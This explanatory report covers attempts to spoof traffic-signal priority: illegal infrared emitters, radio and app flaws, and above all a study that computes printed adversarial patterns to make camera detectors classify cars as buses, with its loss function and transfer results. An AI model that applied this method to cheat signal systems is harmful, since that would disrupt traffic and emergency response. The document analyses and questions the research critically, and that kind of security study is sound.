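| Share of calls that are true | 16% | 95% |

In general, if *p* is the share of traffic that belongs to the class, *d* the share of those vehicles that the detector recognises and *f* the share of other vehicles that it misreads, then:

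share of calls that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is very small, the share of priority calls that are true depends mainly on *f*, the rate at which the detector mistakes other vehicles for priority vehicles. Raising detection from 95% to 100% adds one true call and lifts the share from 16% to 17%. For nine in ten calls to be true at 95% detection, the detector could mistake only about one in 47,000 other vehicles for a priority vehicle.

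Establishing that a detector was that good would take a long test. To see even ten such errors, a city would need to observe about 470,000 vehicles. To measure the detection rate on 500 emergency vehicles, it would have to wait for 2.5 million vehicles to pass this junction, or combine recordings from many junctions, where the cameras and backgrounds differ.

Requiring the same label in several frames filters out brief errors but not persistent ones. A striped delivery van that resembles an ambulance in one frame will probably resemble it in the next, because it is the same van in the same light. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring two frames in a row would cut the false rate from one in a thousand to one in a million. Because they are not independent, the actual reduction is smaller.

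Some of the 19 true calls also come from vehicles that are not entitled to a green light. If half the emergency vehicles were on their way home, only 9 or 10 of the 119 calls would be justified.

A single deliberate deception would be very hard to spot among 100 accidental misclassifications, and a driver who got caught could plausibly blame the software. But a city whose signals interrupted traffic for 100 falsely detected ambulances would have good reason to require a second source of confirmation, even if nobody had ever tried to cheat. Bus priority would give the city less reason to do so, because most priority requests would be correct.

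### What drivers did with infrared emitters

The best evidence on whether drivers would cheat comes from an older way of triggering priority at traffic signals. Many emergency vehicles carry an emitter that flashes infrared light at a receiver on the signal. Unless the flashes are coded, the receiver accepts any light that flashes in the right way. It has the same weakness as a camera system that grants priority based on vehicle class, because it responds to a feature that priority vehicles usually have without identifying who is using it.

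Around 2003, Diana Hefley, a reporter in Everett, Washington, found emitters on sale online to ordinary motorists for $300 to $500. One website recommended them to private investigators, doctors and expecting couples. In nearby Mountlake Terrace, a signal changed unexpectedly while a maintenance crew was working on it, and a red sports car drove through with no police officer in the area. Police and lawmakers told Hefley that they did not know how often people used the devices.

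The largest numbers come from Lynnwood, in the same county. According to HeraldNet's *Illegal devices cheat traffic* (2006), some signals there picked up thousands of infrared "hits" a month, which the city's transportation manager, Les Rubstello, attributed to illegal transmitters in private cars. These attempts failed because two years earlier the city had reprogrammed its system to accept only coded transmitters in its own emergency vehicles. Drivers may have kept trying because their devices still worked elsewhere. The county planned to encrypt 100 or more of its signals the following month.

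Thousands of hits could come from far fewer drivers. Fifty commuters who each passed the same signal twice a day would produce about 2,000 hits in a month of 20 working days. Some hits may also have been legitimate, since the coding also shut out emergency vehicles from neighbouring agencies. Still, one or two drivers are unlikely to account for the Lynnwood figures.

Other places with similar equipment reported no such problem. Automotive Fleet's *Traffic Light Switcher Makes Critics See Red* (2003) reported that Maryland had infrared receivers at about 1,000 junctions and had secured only about 100 of them. Tom Hicks, the state's director of traffic and safety, said there was no evidence that any outsider had illegally changed a light in nearly 15 years. Everett, a few miles from Lynnwood, had used the technology since the early 1980s without a known problem.

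A lack of evidence of misuse means little unless someone has looked carefully for it, and an agency with uncoded receivers has no easy way to tell a commuter's emitter from a fire engine's. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that officials in Las Vegas suspected cabdrivers of changing the lights but had no record of who was doing it. Maryland's clean record and the suspicion about the cabdrivers are therefore both weaker evidence than they sound.

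### The drivers who were caught

The best-documented offender is a man in Longmont, Colorado, who bought an emitter on eBay for $100. In 2006 he received a $50 ticket on suspicion of interfering with a traffic signal, according to the Associated Press' *No Green Light for Driver with Traffic Signal Gadget* (2006). He had used the device for two years and said it had "paid for itself" in time saved. City traffic engineers had noticed that signals at certain junctions were repeatedly disrupted, and that the same white Ford pickup passed each time (Boing Boing, 2006). The city then planned to change the frequency its signals used, according to Engadget's *Opticon-toting driver gets $50 fine for changing traffic light* (2006).

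Carlsbad, California, caught a driver much faster. The city had linked 55 signals on its main roads in a system that raised an alert when something irregular happened. After staff detected a device in a van, a motorcycle officer stopped the driver within minutes, according to local television reports in STATter911's *Preempting the preempters*. The police cited a driver for possessing such a device, an offence with a minimum fine of $2,000.

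Both cases led to penalties under local or state rules, although federal law, in the U.S. Code's *Traffic signal preemption transmitters*, allows up to six months in prison for unauthorised use. Both began when traffic engineers noticed signals behaving oddly. Detection of this kind is more likely to catch people who cheat often and in the same places. A driver who used an emitter once a month, on different roads, would probably have escaped notice.

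Two documented penalties show that some motorists will cheat for a faster commute, and keep doing so for years, but not how common this is. The Lynnwood hits suggest that the practice was more common than the tickets indicate, and a police sergeant there said that offenders were difficult to catch.

### Demonstrations by researchers and hobbyists

A demonstration shows that a trigger can be abused, not that anyone abuses it. The two are easy to confuse with the Flipper Zero, a handheld gadget for experimenting with wireless signals. In *A Device to Turn Traffic Lights Green*, Schneier (2023) passed on a report that a hacker had reprogrammed one to imitate an infrared emitter. Hackaday (2026) judged in *Spoofing an Emergency Traffic Preemption Signal* that none of the claims about Flipper Zeros changing traffic lights had been well verified.

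Hackaday described more careful work by a hobbyist known as xssfox, who bought parts of a Strobecom II system, one of the two main makes of optical preemption equipment, and studied how it communicated. xssfox then used a home-made transmitter to activate the purchased receiver's preemption output and send the receiver a vehicle ID. The tests took place on a workbench, away from any live junction.

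Minnesota approved Strobecom II in May 2021, and MnDOT's *Emitter activated emergency vehicle preemption systems* lists no date for its removal. But the experiment does not show how many real signals would have responded, because some respond only to the ID of a vehicle on file. In the comments on Hackaday's article, a reader who installs such systems wrote that very few departments in the American Northeast use coded IDs. In reply, xssfox wrote that their own city requires them and guessed that other large cities do too. Neither gave a count.

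The Dutch radio flaw was in KAR, a short-range radio system that emergency services and buses in the Netherlands have used since 2005 to change the traffic lights on their routes. DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* reported in 2024 that the security researcher Alwin Peppels had built a device that imitates an emergency vehicle's transmitter and used it to change a light from red to green remotely. Despite KAR's short-range label, the attack works over long distances and can affect several junctions at once, according to heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*.

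Newer Dutch signals use other systems and are not vulnerable. Replacing the older systems is slow, even though the radio receivers are often in separate boxes and can be replaced without changing the lights. Experts expected the work to last until 2030. Neither account reports that anyone had used the flaw to get through traffic faster. Peppels said he was motivated by a liking for digital puzzles and a wish to draw attention to insecure infrastructure.

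The fake cyclists are the closest parallel to a false vehicle class. Some Dutch towns let cyclists use a phone app that notified the signals as they approached, so that the cycle light could turn green sooner. At the DEF CON hacking conference, Neelen and van Duijn (2020) presented *Hacking Traffic Lights*, which described a way to send two such platforms a continuous flow of fake cyclists from any location.

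*Hacking the traffic light of the future*, an account by the researchers' company, Zolder, reports that one of the two platforms required no authentication and that neither could reliably distinguish one cyclist from another. If there was no other traffic at the junction, the cycle light turned green at once; otherwise, the wait became shorter. The safeguards against conflicting greens kept working, and the researchers compared the effect to someone constantly pressing the crossing button.

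On the other platform, each message included the sender's road user type. The researchers changed this from cyclist to tram before the message left the phone. This is the same deception as making a camera falsely report a bus, except that it alters text instead of an image. They did not show that any signal gave the imaginary tram special treatment. In DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app*, Neelen said there was no indication yet that anyone could pose as a road user other than a cyclist. The apps went offline for improvement.

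### From emitters to printed patterns

Drivers could buy the infrared devices ready to use. The man in Longmont bought his on eBay for $100, whereas imitating the Strobecom and Dutch radio systems required people interested in taking equipment apart. A pattern that worked reliably on real streets would be more like the eBay device, because one skilled person could compute it and everyone else would only have to print it.

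A pattern would also be riskier to use. Infrared is invisible, so the engineers in Longmont had to identify the vehicle responsible from the timing of the disruptions. A printed pattern only works in plain view of the camera, so if the system keeps its video, the recording shows the car that carried it. The benefit would usually be smaller too, because an emitter triggers preemption, while a car that registers as a bus would normally get only priority.

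## The printed pattern that made a car register as a bus

Shapira and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel raised this threat for traffic signals in a study released in November 2022. They set out to compute one pattern that would make the detector report any car as a class chosen in advance, and keep doing so as the car drove towards a fixed camera. In most of their tests that class was "bus".

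### What the attacker has and knows

Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who has a few minutes of video from the camera at the junction, or from another camera with a similar view of the road. Such footage is easy to find because many road cameras stream live on the internet. The attacker also knows that the traffic system uses one of several common detectors, but not which one. The attacker does not need to break into the city's network or touch the camera.

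The attacker needs copies of the likely detectors, because the method computes the pattern from the model's internals. Anyone can download the standard versions of YOLO, so an attacker can prepare for several of them at once. But an attacker would not have a copy of a detector that a company trained on its own footage and kept private, even if the company had started from YOLO. The study includes no such detector.

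It also takes for granted that the signals favour whatever the detector labels as a bus, which is true of few junctions so far.

### Why changing a class is harder than hiding a car

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to make a detector fail. An attack can make a real object vanish from the output, make false objects appear, or keep a real object's box but change its label, as when a stop sign was labeled an umbrella. Vanishing does not help a driver who wants a green light, because a car that the camera misses does not trigger a request for green and may wait longer than it otherwise would.

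Switching a car's class takes more work than hiding the car because of how the detector's scores combine. Candidate A in the earlier table had an objectness of 0.90, a car score of 0.80 and a bus score of 0.10. A pattern that cut its objectness to 0.30 would hide it, because 0.30 × 0.80 is 0.24, just below the usual threshold of 0.25. To turn the same candidate into a bus, the pattern must keep the objectness high and raise the bus score above the car score. If it only lowers the car score, "truck" may get the top score, or the candidate may fall below the threshold and disappear.

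Earlier experiments had the same problem. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) computed patterns to hide people from YOLOv2, an early version of the detector. They pasted each pattern onto photographs of pedestrians and measured what share of its original detections the detector still made. With a pattern that lowered objectness, the detector still made 26% of them. With one that lowered only the "person" score, it made 78%, compared with 87% for random noise. Lowering the class score also tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One pattern computed in part to lower that score came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector favoured the label "teddy bear" over "person".

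An attack can make a detector label a car as a bus without being designed to do so. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached screens to full-size cars to stop YOLOv2 from reporting a car, and in some frames it reported a bus or truck instead. They considered this error too mild and changed their method to avoid it, after which YOLOv2 mostly labelled the car as a cake, a boat, a person or a traffic light. It therefore seems easy to make a detector mistake a car for a bus, but difficult to get that label every time.

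Printing makes it even harder to control the label. When an attacker can alter every pixel of a digital image, mislabelling objects is almost as easy as hiding them. Chow and colleagues cut YOLOv3's average precision on a standard image collection from 83% to 0.3% by making objects vanish, and to between 2% and 5% by mislabelling them. A print covers only part of the scene, and its appearance changes with the light and the camera angle. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) tried to use a poster under a traffic light to make a self-driving car's camera read red as green. One of their patterns changed the label in digital images, but when they printed it, the detector stopped detecting the red light without detecting a green one.

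### How the pattern is computed

Chow and colleagues describe this kind of attack as training a detector in reverse. A program keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image until the output is wrong in the way the attacker wants, whereas training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the model until its output is correct.

Shapira and colleagues did this with video of ordinary traffic. For each frame, their program ran the detector on the unaltered picture and recorded the box around each car. It then pasted the current pattern onto every suitable car, scaled and shifted to match the car's place in the view, and ran the detector again. It used the new scores to calculate a loss, a number that is lower when the detector is closer to reporting buses. It changed the pattern's pixels slightly to reduce the loss and went on to more frames. The cars differed in type, colour, distance and angle, so a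 pattern that worked on only one car would have had a high loss. Small random changes in brightness, contrast and noise simulated the effects of printing and filming.

After pasting the pattern, the program has to decide which of the detector's candidates belong to each car. This step made more difference than any other the researchers tested. The obvious method, which Thys and colleagues had used for people, is to take the candidates that still carry the original class. It works badly here because once a candidate changes from "car" to "truck", the calculation no longer includes it, so nothing pushes it on towards "bus".

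Shapira and colleagues selected candidates by position instead of class. A candidate counts as part of a car if its box overlaps the car's original box by more than a set threshold, measured by intersection over union. The program selects candidates before non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, so it works on every candidate that could later produce a "car" label. When the researchers went back to selecting candidates by class, the switch rate fell from 94.6% to 55.3%. Double detections rose from 12.2% to 42.6%, as one would expect if the pattern had converted only some of each car's candidates.

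The program looks for the pattern *p* that minimises this sum:

λ₁ · L(lower car) + (1 − λ₁) · L(raise bus) + λ₂ · L(smooth)

- L(lower car) is the average of −ln(1 − car score) over the matched candidates that the detector still labels as cars. It is large when the car score is near 1 and close to zero when the score is near 0.
- L(raise bus) is the average of −ln(bus score) over all matched candidates, whatever their current label. It shrinks as the bus score approaches 1.
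- L(smooth), known as total variation, adds up the differences in colour between neighbouring pixels. It penalises fine speckle, which a camera is unlikely to capture clearly, and favours larger patches of similar colour.

In the earlier table, for example, candidates A, B and C lie on the same car and pass the threshold. Only A and B are labelled as cars, so only they count towards the first term. Their car scores of 0.80 and 0.70 give 1.61 and 1.20, an average of about 1.41. All three count towards the second term, where their bus scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 give 2.30, 1.61 and 0.51, an average of about 1.47. A contributes most to both terms, so the next change to the pattern will tend to target A most.

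The weight λ₁ sets the balance between lowering the car score and raising the bus score, and λ₂ sets how much smoothness counts. Shapira and colleagues put more weight on raising the bus score. If the car score collapsed first, a candidate could fall below the threshold before it had become a bus, and the car might simply vanish. (Their sentence explaining λ₁ has the two directions the wrong way round, but the definitions of the terms are clear.)

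The researchers considered an attacker who does not know which detection model a city has chosen. For this case, the program calculates the loss on each of several detectors and uses the average.

### Results on road video

The researchers downloaded three clips from different traffic cameras: one of eight minutes, one of six minutes and one of 14 seconds. They took 2,000 frames from each of the longer clips, using 1,500 to compute a pattern and 500 to test it. They used the short clip only for testing. Throughout, they pasted the pattern into the video digitally.

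For comparison, they also pasted in a pattern of random colours. The table gives the switch rates on YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, in per cent:

| Pattern | Tested on clip 1 | Tested on clip 2 | Tested on clip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 4.2 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| Computed on clip 1 | 94.6 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Computed on clip 2 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 88.0 |

The random pattern serves as a control, because covering part of a car with anything might confuse a detector. On clip 2, it made the detector classify more than one car in eight as a bus. (The text gives the random pattern's average as 8.5%, but these three figures average 8.1%.) The computed patterns still succeeded at least six times as often on every clip, so covering part of the car does not fully explain their success.

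The most relevant figures for the assumed attacker come from testing a pattern on a clip it was not made from. They range from 88.0% to 93.5%, hardly lower than the rest. This suggests that footage from a similar camera is nearly as good for making a pattern as footage from the target camera, at least when the detector is the same.

The same-clip figures are weaker evidence than they look. Shapira and colleagues do not explain how they divided the frames. If test frames came from between the training frames, the pattern was tested on the same cars it was trained on, filmed a fraction of a second apart. Patterns tested on another clip did not have this advantage.

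The sample is also smaller than it seems. The researchers report 1,084 "car objects" in the test frames of clip 1, 509 in clip 2 and 217 in clip 3, but these count the same car again in each frame where it is detected. With 2,000 frames spread evenly over eight minutes, a car in view for five seconds would appear in about 20 of them. Clip 3 averages between one and two cars a frame for 14 seconds, so its 217 detections may come from just a few vehicles.

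For the same reason, a 94.6% switch rate does not mean that 94.6% of drivers would succeed. The same rate could result if every car failed to switch in one frame out of 20, which a tracker would probably smooth over, or if one car in 20 never switched. A traffic signal would respond very differently in these two cases, and the study does not report the per-vehicle results needed to distinguish them.

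The rates may also leave out distant cars. While computing the pattern, the program skipped cars that were very small in the picture or partly outside it, since a camera could not see the pattern clearly on them. The researchers do not state whether the tests skipped them too. Leaving out distant cars would matter because bus priority works best when the signal detects a bus early, while it is still far away.

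### Trucks, but no ambulances

With "truck" as the target, the switch rate on clip 1 was 88.9%, so the method is not limited to buses. Shapira and colleagues also name emergency vehicles as possible targets. Making a car register as an ambulance would be a more serious deception, but they did not test it.

They probably could not have done so with the detectors they used. They do not name the training data, but developers commonly train YOLO and Faster R-CNN on COCO, a public collection of labelled images. Ultralytics' *COCO Dataset*, a guide from the company behind YOLOv5, lists 80 classes, including car, bus and truck but not ambulance, fire engine or police car. A detector trained on COCO therefore cannot label a vehicle as an ambulance.

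A city that wanted its cameras to recognise ambulances would therefore need a detector with extra training. Unless the supplier published that detector, an attacker would have to compute the pattern on a substitute, and it might not work on the real one. The results for buses don't show how often it would work, because no one knows whether detectors score cars as close to ambulances as they do to buses.

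### What counts as a switch

Shapira and colleagues report a double-detection rate beside each switch rate. In one result, 94.6% of patched cars were reported as buses and 12.2% were reported as both a car and a bus. Some cars must be in both groups, because the two rates are percentages of the same patched cars and add up to 106.8%.

If the detector reported 12.2% of the cars as both car and bus, it can have reported at most 87.8% as buses alone. If the headline figure of 94.6% counts every double detection as a switch, the share reported as buses alone falls to 82.4%. The true share is therefore between 82.4% and 87.8%, still high but below 94.6%.

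Double detections do not always count as switches, though. With the random pattern on YOLOv3, the switch rate was 3.1% and the double-detection rate 40.6%. Perhaps a car counts as switched when its most confident label is "bus", even if a weaker "car" label remains. That would explain both cases, but the study's definitions neither confirm it nor rule it out.

The 40.6% is odd because a meaningless pattern should not make a detector report one car as two vehicles so often. YOLOv3 may have reported many of these cars as both car and bus without any pattern. The study gives no double-detection rate for cars without a pattern, so there is no way to tell how much of the 40.6% the pattern caused.

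If that explanation of the switch rate is right, the pattern would fool a signal at about that rate if the signal acts on the most confident label. It would succeed more often if the signal responds to any bus label, and less often if the signal treats a double detection as a warning sign.

### When the detector is a different model

The attacker in the study does not know which detector the city uses, so the results on models the pattern was not made for matter a great deal. Besides three versions of YOLO, the researchers tested Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each of them, whereas YOLO locates and classifies objects in one pass.

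Each cell below gives the switch rate and then the double-detection rate, in per cent:

| Detector tested | Random colours | YOLOv3 pattern | YOLOv4 pattern | YOLOv5s pattern | Pattern for two YOLO versions | Pattern for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 3.1 / 40.6 | 90.5 / 14.4 | 23.1 / 60.0 | 9.7 / 31.2 | 29.7 / 35.3 | 77.8 / 25.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 3.2 / 0 | 42.5 / 27.6 | 88.0 / 12.3 | 10.4 / 43.0 | 88.0 / 23.1 | 87.6 / 30.7 |
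| YOLOv5s | 4.2 / 7.1 | 40.3 / 61.3 | 19.7 / 41.1 | 94.6 / 12.2 | 85.6 / 24.4 | 86.3 / 25.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.5 / 14.5 | 40.3 / 58.3 | 17.9 / 45.2 | 47.8 / 46.7 | 49.0 / 56.1 | 56.9 / 45.3 |

Each pattern worked well on the model it was made for and much worse on the others. The YOLOv5s pattern, the most successful on its own model, switched only 9.7% of cars on YOLOv3. Even if a traffic system responded to any bus label, this pattern would have gained the attacker little or nothing over random colours on YOLOv3, because at most 40.9% of cars could have received such a label with the pattern and at least 40.6% did with random colours.

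Whether detectors belong to the same family does not predict a pattern's success either. The YOLOv5s pattern did far better on Faster R-CNN (47.8%) than on the other two models in its own family. An attacker could not have guessed this from the models' designs and would have had to test the pattern on each one.

Shapira and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that an attacker need not know the exact model. The table supports this conclusion for a city that uses one of the three YOLO versions unmodified. The three-model pattern switched 77.8% to 87.6% of cars, depending on the version. Its results were less clean than those of the single-model patterns, with double detections on about a quarter to a third of cars.

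That result applies when the attacker's list of suspected models includes the one in use. Only Faster R-CNN was clearly missing from the list, and the three-model pattern reached a rate of 56.9% on it, with 45.3% double detections. Adding two more models to YOLOv5s had raised the rate by only nine percentage points. A rate of 57% is still a concern, because a car that registers as a bus in half the frames might trigger a badly designed system. However, the figure comes from one test on one unfamiliar detector.

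The column for two versions could have been a second test of this kind, but its caption does not fit the numbers. According to the caption, the researchers computed the pattern on YOLOv4 and YOLOv3, yet it switched only 29.7% of the cars on YOLOv3 and 85.6% on YOLOv5s. This suggests that the caption is probably wrong and the second model was YOLOv5s. In that case, YOLOv3 was the unfamiliar model, and the pattern mostly failed on it. The study exists in only one version, so there is no later correction to settle the point.

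All these detectors are now old. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) traces their development up to successors that no longer need non-maximum suppression, the step that lets double detections through.

### The toy cars

For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on paper and put it on two remote-controlled toy cars, one red and one white. YOLO recognised both as cars when they carried no pattern. The researchers drove each car towards a camera and filmed it for three or four seconds, which gave about 80 frames per video.

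The printed pattern had a switch rate of 95.9%, with 7.5% double detections. A random print of the same size and shape had a switch rate of 3.7% and no double detections. This is the study's best evidence that the effect survives printing and filming, because the test used a physical print and a real camera.

The printed pattern did slightly better than the best digital one, which is surprising because printing usually weakens such patterns. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a real print always sits exactly where it should, while their program sometimes pasted the digital pattern slightly out of place. That may be part of the reason, but the toy test was also easier in other ways. It showed one car at a time, driving straight at the camera for a few seconds, while the road clips showed mixed traffic.

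If the rate covers one video of each car, it is based on about 160 frames, and the detector failed to switch from car to bus in about seven of them. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so this is much weaker evidence than 160 separate trials. If the seven failures came at the start, when the car was farthest away, the pattern may have a distance limit that a longer drive would have exposed.

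The researchers also tried the print on two other parts of the toys and in two altered proportions. The switch rate ranged from 72.6% to 94.2%, and double detections rose in every case. The highest rate came from one of the other positions and nearly matched the original position's rate, but a third of the detections there were double, so the detector can have reported that car as a bus alone in at most 66.7% of frames. The researchers concluded that a print should match the conditions under which the program computed it.

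In a separate test of how much the pasting method contributed, the researchers computed another pattern with the simpler method of Thys and colleagues, which puts the pattern at the centre of each car's box, wherever the car is in the view. When printed and placed on the toys, this pattern changed 63.3% to 70.1% of detections from car to bus, depending on its position. Someone less skilled or patient than the researchers might get results closer to these.

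In all these tests, the researchers measured the detector's label in each frame. They did not connect the detector to a tracker or a signal controller, so no light changed for either toy car. They also link to a short video of the attack on a real car but report no switch rate for it. All physical measurements in the study come from the toy cars.

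## Whether the pattern would work on a real street

Shapira and colleagues printed a pattern that changed the detected class of toy cars as they drove straight at a camera for a few seconds. On a street, a pattern would have to fill enough of the camera's pixels while the car was still some distance away, and keep working as the viewing angle changed and in glare, rain and darkness. The detector would have to classify the car as a bus for long enough to affect the signal, and the attacker would probably have to design the pattern without a copy of that detector.

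### Patterns on full-size cars and scale models

Researchers have fooled detectors with patterns on real cars, though mostly to stop the detector from recognising the car at all. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) put computed patterns on the bodywork of a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, leaving the windows, lights and tyres clear. They took 120 photographs in five places, from 8 to 12 metres away and up to 45 degrees to either side. The detector, Faster R-CNN, always recognised the cars without the pattern, but with it recognised them in only 29 of the 120 photographs (24%) and 120 of 453 video frames (26%).

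These cars were full size and photographed from many directions, so they provide stronger physical evidence than the toy cars. However, Huang, Gao and colleagues did not choose a target label, and they counted any failure to report "car" as a success. In the examples they show, the detector reported a bird. Any particular wrong label could have appeared in at most 76% of the photographs, and the share labelled "bus" was probably close to zero, since nobody had aimed for it.

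Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, went further toward hiding the vehicle from the detector. They computed a texture that covers the whole body of a vehicle and lowers the detector's score for every class at once, then tested it on a 3D-printed Tesla Model 3 at one-tenth scale. On YOLOv3, the detector they had targeted, average precision for the car was 90.8% with a plain copy of the model and 8.8% with the textured one. Such a texture lowers the bus score along with the car score, so this result does little to show whether a car could pass as a bus.

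Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they matched their surroundings and the detector classified them as background. To test this physically, they 3D-printed small models, projected the edited pictures onto them and photographed the result with a smartphone. The detector's confidence clearly fell. But each projected picture was made for one view of one scene, whereas a car approaching a junction looks different to the camera in every frame. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its material or changes of viewpoint.

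### Enough pixels on the pattern

Suppose a roadside camera records images 1,920 pixels wide across a 60-degree view. At 50 metres, the view is about 58 metres wide, so a printed pattern 60 centimetres wide covers about 20 pixels. Many detectors first shrink the image, often to 640 pixels across, which reduces the pattern to about 7 pixels. At 20 metres, the pattern would cover about 17 pixels after shrinking. A car 50 metres away would be about 20 pixels wide in the shrunken image, which may be enough for the detector to recognise it but leaves very little room for a detailed pattern.

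D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, measured how quickly a pattern loses its effect with distance. They used a QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle, and pointed its camera at a printed stop sign. An image generator produced the patterns, which kept them closer to natural pictures than to coloured noise. With the vehicle and the sign standing still, the researchers recorded the detector's confidence in "stop sign" for 15 seconds at a time. The table shows the change in confidence for the largest of their three sizes:

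| Distance | Confidence, plain sign | White square | Black square | Three computed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

The detector was most confident about the plain sign at 90 centimetres, but the computed patterns had almost no effect at that distance. A detector can therefore recognise an object from farther away than a pattern can disturb it. This is a problem for anyone using a pattern to get bus priority, which works best with early detection. At 60 centimetres, the plain black square had a larger effect than any of the computed patterns, so part of the effect came simply from covering the sign.

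The distances do not convert directly to a street, where the car, the print and the lens are all different, but the share of the picture that the pattern fills gives a rough comparison. The largest pattern filled about 14% of the picture at 30 centimetres and would have filled about 1.6% at 90 centimetres. The 60-centimetre print in the example above, if square, would fill about 0.1% of a 1,920 × 1,080 picture at 20 metres.

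Physical tests are commonly done at short distances. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) describes a typical test, in which researchers hid a vehicle from YOLOv3 while filming it from 1 to 5 metres away, within 30 degrees of straight on. VivaCity's sensors, by contrast, are supposed to classify road users up to 100 metres away.

A sharper camera does not necessarily help the attacker. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, found that patterns computed on pictures about 600 pixels across often fail on driving footage of 1,200 pixels or more, where each person fills a smaller part of the frame. They reduced the problem by padding their training pictures so that people kept the same size in pixels. Shapira and colleagues assume the attacker has footage from the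 right kind of camera, and such an attacker could avoid much of this mismatch.

### Angle, glare, rain and night

A camera eight metres above the road looks down at about 11 degrees on a car 40 metres away and at about 39 degrees when the car is 10 metres away, so the pattern's shape in the image changes as the car approaches. In simulations by Suryanto and colleagues, the camera's upward or downward tilt affected their camouflage more than its distance or its direction around the car did. This suggests that tests with a camera at bumper height are a poor guide to how the pattern would perform against a camera on a pole.

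Attackers can design patterns for steep views, though. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing to hide pedestrians from high-mounted roadside cameras. They computed the pattern partly on 3D figures in many poses, rendered from different camera positions. In physical tests, the detector's average confidence fell from 84% to 39%. The experiment tested hiding people, so it doesn't show how often cars would register as buses, but it does give reason not to assume that a camera is safe because it is mounted high.

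Glare can hide a pattern that works in less realistic images. Suryanto and colleagues tested an earlier vehicle camouflage that had cut YOLOv3's average precision to 52% in the software its designers used. In a more realistic simulator, average precision with the same design was 92%, compared with nearly 100% for a plain car. Reflections from the metallic bodywork hid most of the texture. A wet road and wet paint would add more reflections, and at night an approaching car's headlights point towards the camera.

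Darkness alone does not reliably protect a detector from these patterns. Huang, Gao and colleagues tested patterned clothing on simulated people at three levels of brightness, using two versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, and concluded that the attack was generally weaker in the dark. Their figures support this for only one version. The detector based on the VGG-16 network recognised a standing person in 15% of the darkest pictures and 2% of the brightest. The one based on ResNet-101 recognised a standing person in 10% of the darkest pictures and 13% of the brightest, and a sitting person in 49% and 62%, so the pattern worked slightly better against it in the dark.

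Movement also blurs a pattern. In videos of volunteers walking towards a camera, the same researchers found that blur helped the detector. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres during a 1/100-second exposure, and 46 centimetres during the 1/30-second exposure that a camera might need at night. Most of that movement is towards the camera, so it causes much less blur than the same movement across the camera's view would.

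There is less evidence on rain. Attackers can compute patterns using simulated fog and rain, which should make the patterns more robust, but simulation is a weak substitute for testing a wet print filmed through a dirty lens.

### A chosen label that lasts

The best outdoor evidence on whether an attacker can choose the label a detector assigns comes from tests on traffic lights. In an earlier test by Pavlitska and colleagues, a printed pattern hid a red light from the detector instead of making it classify the light as green. They also tested posters on a closed site, where their research car drove itself towards real traffic lights with posters up to 80 centimetres square beneath them. In some runs, the car classified a red light as green and continued without slowing down.

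The car's software compared each detection with earlier frames and with a map of the site's traffic lights, which made it much harder to fool than a detector alone. Under a bright, clear sky, the posters slightly lowered the software's confidence but never changed the label. Under cloud, the label sometimes began to switch between red and green as the car came closer, and the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking hard. Within two metres, the software always recovered the correct colour. Where several lights controlled the same movement, a poster under one of them had no effect because the software relied on the others.

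Pavlitska and colleagues give no success rate, and the distances they report are unclear. They state that the car was between 1 and 7 metres from the light, yet they also say the attack began to fail below 7 metres. They had advantages too, including a full copy of the detector and photographs of the lights at the site. Even so, their printed pattern worked outdoors on a moving vehicle's complete vision system, producing the label they had chosen and changing what the vehicle did.

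The posters that worked looked more like traffic lights than the group's earlier patterns did, so the detector may have been responding partly to something resembling a green light. A pattern for the label "bus" might likewise end up looking like a crude picture of a bus, and people could then guess its purpose more easily.

How long a false label must last depends on the software that receives it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in commercial cars, where the sign reader stores a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attacker therefore needs to succeed only once to create a false sign, but hiding a real one requires success at every moment when the system could detect it.

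As with a false sign, the effect of a false bus label depends on how the software combines detections across frames. Suppose a pattern makes the detector report "bus" in 10% of frames, and that errors in different frames are independent. Over 30 frames, at least one bus label will appear 96% of the time, which is enough if the software holds a bus request after a single detection. If the software instead requires 30 bus labels in a row, even a pattern that works in 90% of frames will succeed only 4% of the time. Real errors come in clusters, so neither figure would be this extreme in practice. Still, a pattern that performs poorly in laboratory tests could trigger a signal system that acts on a single detection.

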